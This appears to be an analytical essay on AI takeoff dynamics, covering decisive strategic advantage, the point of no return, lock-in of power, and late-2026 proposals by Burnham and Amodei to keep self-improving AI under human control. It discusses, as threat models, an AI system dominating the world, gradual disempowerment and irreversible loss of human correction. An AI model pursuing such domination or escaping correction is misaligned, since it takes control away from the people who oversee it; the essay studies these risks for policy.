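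An actor can have such an advantage without using it. Bostrom's example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It may have been able to dominate the world, but it did not try. He thinks an AI system might be less hesitant, because much of what holds governments back, such as fear of losing what they already have, need not apply to it.

People usually associate this kind of advantage with a fast takeoff, but Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a soft takeoff, lasting years, can produce one too. His reasoning is easiest to follow if the lead stays the same in calendar time while progress speeds up. A project that is six months ahead has the following advantage over its nearest rival:

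| Doubling time of AI capability | Leader's capability compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

If the doubling time falls from twelve months to one over several years, the leader goes from slightly better to overwhelmingly better, even though neither project's capability jumps and the rival's lag in months never grows. Ord likewise expects recursive self-improvement to favor a winner-take-all outcome by widening the gap between a leading system and one a few months behind. Kokotajlo adds that the first advantage can be small, since a conqueror can use each gain to win the next.

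This argument could fail in two ways. Rivals may copy or steal the leader's methods, shrinking the lead from six months to a few weeks as progress speeds up. With a doubling time of one month, a two-week lead makes the leader only 1.4 times as capable. Even being 64 times as capable may not be enough for domination if the rival has nuclear weapons that the leader cannot disable. A soft takeoff can still produce a decisive strategic advantage, but it gives other countries more time to prevent one.

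### The point of no return

Kokotajlo admits that the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, will probably be a period rather than a single day. It could come when a dangerous system takes over, when a company first deploys that system or finishes training it, or years earlier, if people make an irreversible mistake with weaker AI.

People can lose the chance to control AI before any visible takeoff. Suppose that in 2027 the leading companies adopt a flawed method for making AI safe. Governments write it into law, people stop listening to critics, and companies build every later system on that method. Those systems become superintelligent in 2032. People may have lost their chance in 2027 or soon after, when AI was still below human level and economic output was growing normally.

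With the same rise in capability, the point of no return can also come long after takeoff. For example, AI might become superintelligent in 2032 and transform the economy by 2035, but people might still be able to correct it until governments gave it control of their armies and courts in 2045. Economic growth is therefore a poor warning sign, as Kokotajlo argues, and so is capability alone.

Instead of defining takeoff speed by growth, he suggests calling a takeoff slower the more it meets five conditions before the point of no return: smaller AI failures occur that people can learn from, the important systems differ from one another, many people are alarmed about the risks, several projects are at the front, and the world has already become strange and fast-moving. Only the last condition involves speed in the ordinary sense. A two-year takeoff that met all five could therefore count as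 slower than a ten-year takeoff run by a single secret project in which nothing went wrong until the end.

These conditions are closer to what matters than a doubling of output, but they are hard to apply. Someone has to decide how to classify a takeoff that meets only three of them. The period they apply to also ends at an event that people may recognize only in retrospect, if at all, because it depends on what they could have done but didn't. "Slow" is a poor name for the result because most people will assume it refers to calendar time.

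Passing the point of no return is not necessarily a disaster, because how bad it is to lose control depends on what people did while they had it. If they built AI that reliably does what is good for them and then find that they can no longer change it, they have lost their influence, but perhaps little else.

### Three meanings of stability

People who hope for a "stable" transition may mean that institutions can keep up with it, that no one gains too much power, or that the world eventually settles down.

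Institutions keep up if courts, legislatures and regulators can respond to one change before the next arrives. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law and AI doubles in capability every year, AI is four times as capable by the time the law takes effect. If it doubles every three months, it is 256 times as capable. The law can therefore be obsolete when it takes effect even without a sudden jump in capability. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human labor comes with taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, while AI labor has few equivalents, so a slow legislature also gives AI an advantage over human workers.

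Power stays divided if no project gains a decisive strategic advantage. This does not guarantee human control, although people often treat it as the safe outcome. In gradual disempowerment, competition between many firms and states pushes people aside, and a single authority could stop this more easily. Kokotajlo argues that people cannot count on rival AI systems to keep each other in check, because European empires took over much of the world while fighting one another. In the early 1960s, Good wanted there to be only one ultraintelligent machine in the end, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. That would remove the danger of war between machines, but the outcome would then depend on who controlled the United Nations.

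The third meaning is about the world afterward, where technology and power can settle independently of each other. Technology may level off, as Ord expects once a process of self-improvement reaches its limits, or keep accelerating for a long time. Who holds power, and what they use it for, may become fixed or stay open to change.

| | Power becomes locked in | Power stays open to change |
|---|---|---|
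| Technology levels off | A permanent regime with advanced but unchanging machines | A new normal in which politics continues |
| Technology keeps accelerating | A permanent regime whose machines keep improving | Upheaval without a foreseeable end |

Lock-in can happen without a superintelligence. Jedlička's example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails. American railways had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory did much to settle which one became standard. Once companies had laid enough track, changing the gauge was too expensive. AI could make political arrangements last much longer than a railway standard, because a ruler whose police and officials are machines does not need to fear that they will desert. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence they describe "effectively irreversible", so it belongs in the left-hand column.

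Hardly any of the definitions specify what happens afterward. A definition based on infinite growth in finite time can't specify it, because the equation has no meaning past the critical date. Bostrom's takeoff ends when a machine reaches strong superintelligence, whatever it does next. Kurzweil's Singularity changes human life irreversibly, but the new way of living may keep changing. Only a definition based on the point of no return rules out many of the outcomes in the table. Under that definition, people lose their influence for good, but AI systems might go on competing among themselves.

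### Burnham's tipping point

Politicians and executives combined several of these ideas in statements at the end of November 2026. On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a "tipping point". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes this as the point at which AI would be able to improve itself without human direction, in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling.

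This definition sets a threshold that AI could reach gradually, as people do less of the work of building new models. Its condition on control is that people can no longer *guarantee* it, which is far easier to meet than an actual loss of control. That condition may already hold. Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If it does hold, the tipping point differs from the present only in that AI would improve itself without human direction.

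Burnham wants countries to agree on four safeguards. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This describes control better than the encyclopedia wording because it names three things that can be tested separately. For example, a company might be able to shut a model down immediately but be unable to tell when it should. The other safeguards are openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

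### Amodei's waiting period

On the same day, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed rules for AI companies. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a pause and lists five principles for legislation, one of which is a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. The proposal, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), describes self-improvement as a spectrum, from AI that writes code for filtering data to AI that builds its own successors with no human intervention or understanding. It would draw a line between these by making a company wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

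Full self-improvement is defined by human involvement, much like Burnham's tipping point, but the proposed remedy, a waiting period, addresses speed. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's comparison of the waiting period to a "control rod", which slows a nuclear reaction. The assumption is that people will use the extra time to stay involved, but a company could wait 90 days and then let the new model build its successor unsupervised.

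The rule gains less time when progress is smooth, because the company continues research with its existing model during the wait. If a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, the existing one does in 60 days what the new one would do in 40, so the wait sets research back by 20 days at the new pace. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the setback is 54 days. A waiting period therefore delays progress much more when capability jumps than when it improves in small steps, and it may not apply at all if no new model counts as "significantly" more capable.

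Two forecasts support this. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 126 days, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement from January 2027. Both estimates use models by the AI Futures Project, so they aren't independent. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but both estimated delays are much shorter than that.

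If the waiting period covered every new model, each round of the loop would take at least 60 days, so by Ord's theorem growth could not become infinite in finite time. This would be a weak safeguard, because AI's capability could still grow 729-fold in a year if each of six rounds tripled it.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. Amodei says the wait may grow, and that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Häggström compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 when the only sensible thing is to stop. Lifland also favors a pause, followed by an attempt to negotiate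 a slowdown with China. He considers the waiting period a good first step, but too short.

Their disagreement with Amodei is partly about what makes AI dangerous. If the danger is speed, each week of delay reduces it a little. If the danger is reaching a level of capability that nobody knows how to control, slowing down helps only if people learn how to control it in the meantime, which Lifland expects to take many years. Gradual disempowerment fits neither description well. An AI system that replaces a firm's staff, obeys its owners and never works on its successor would pass Burnham's first test and would not be subject to Amodei's waiting period.
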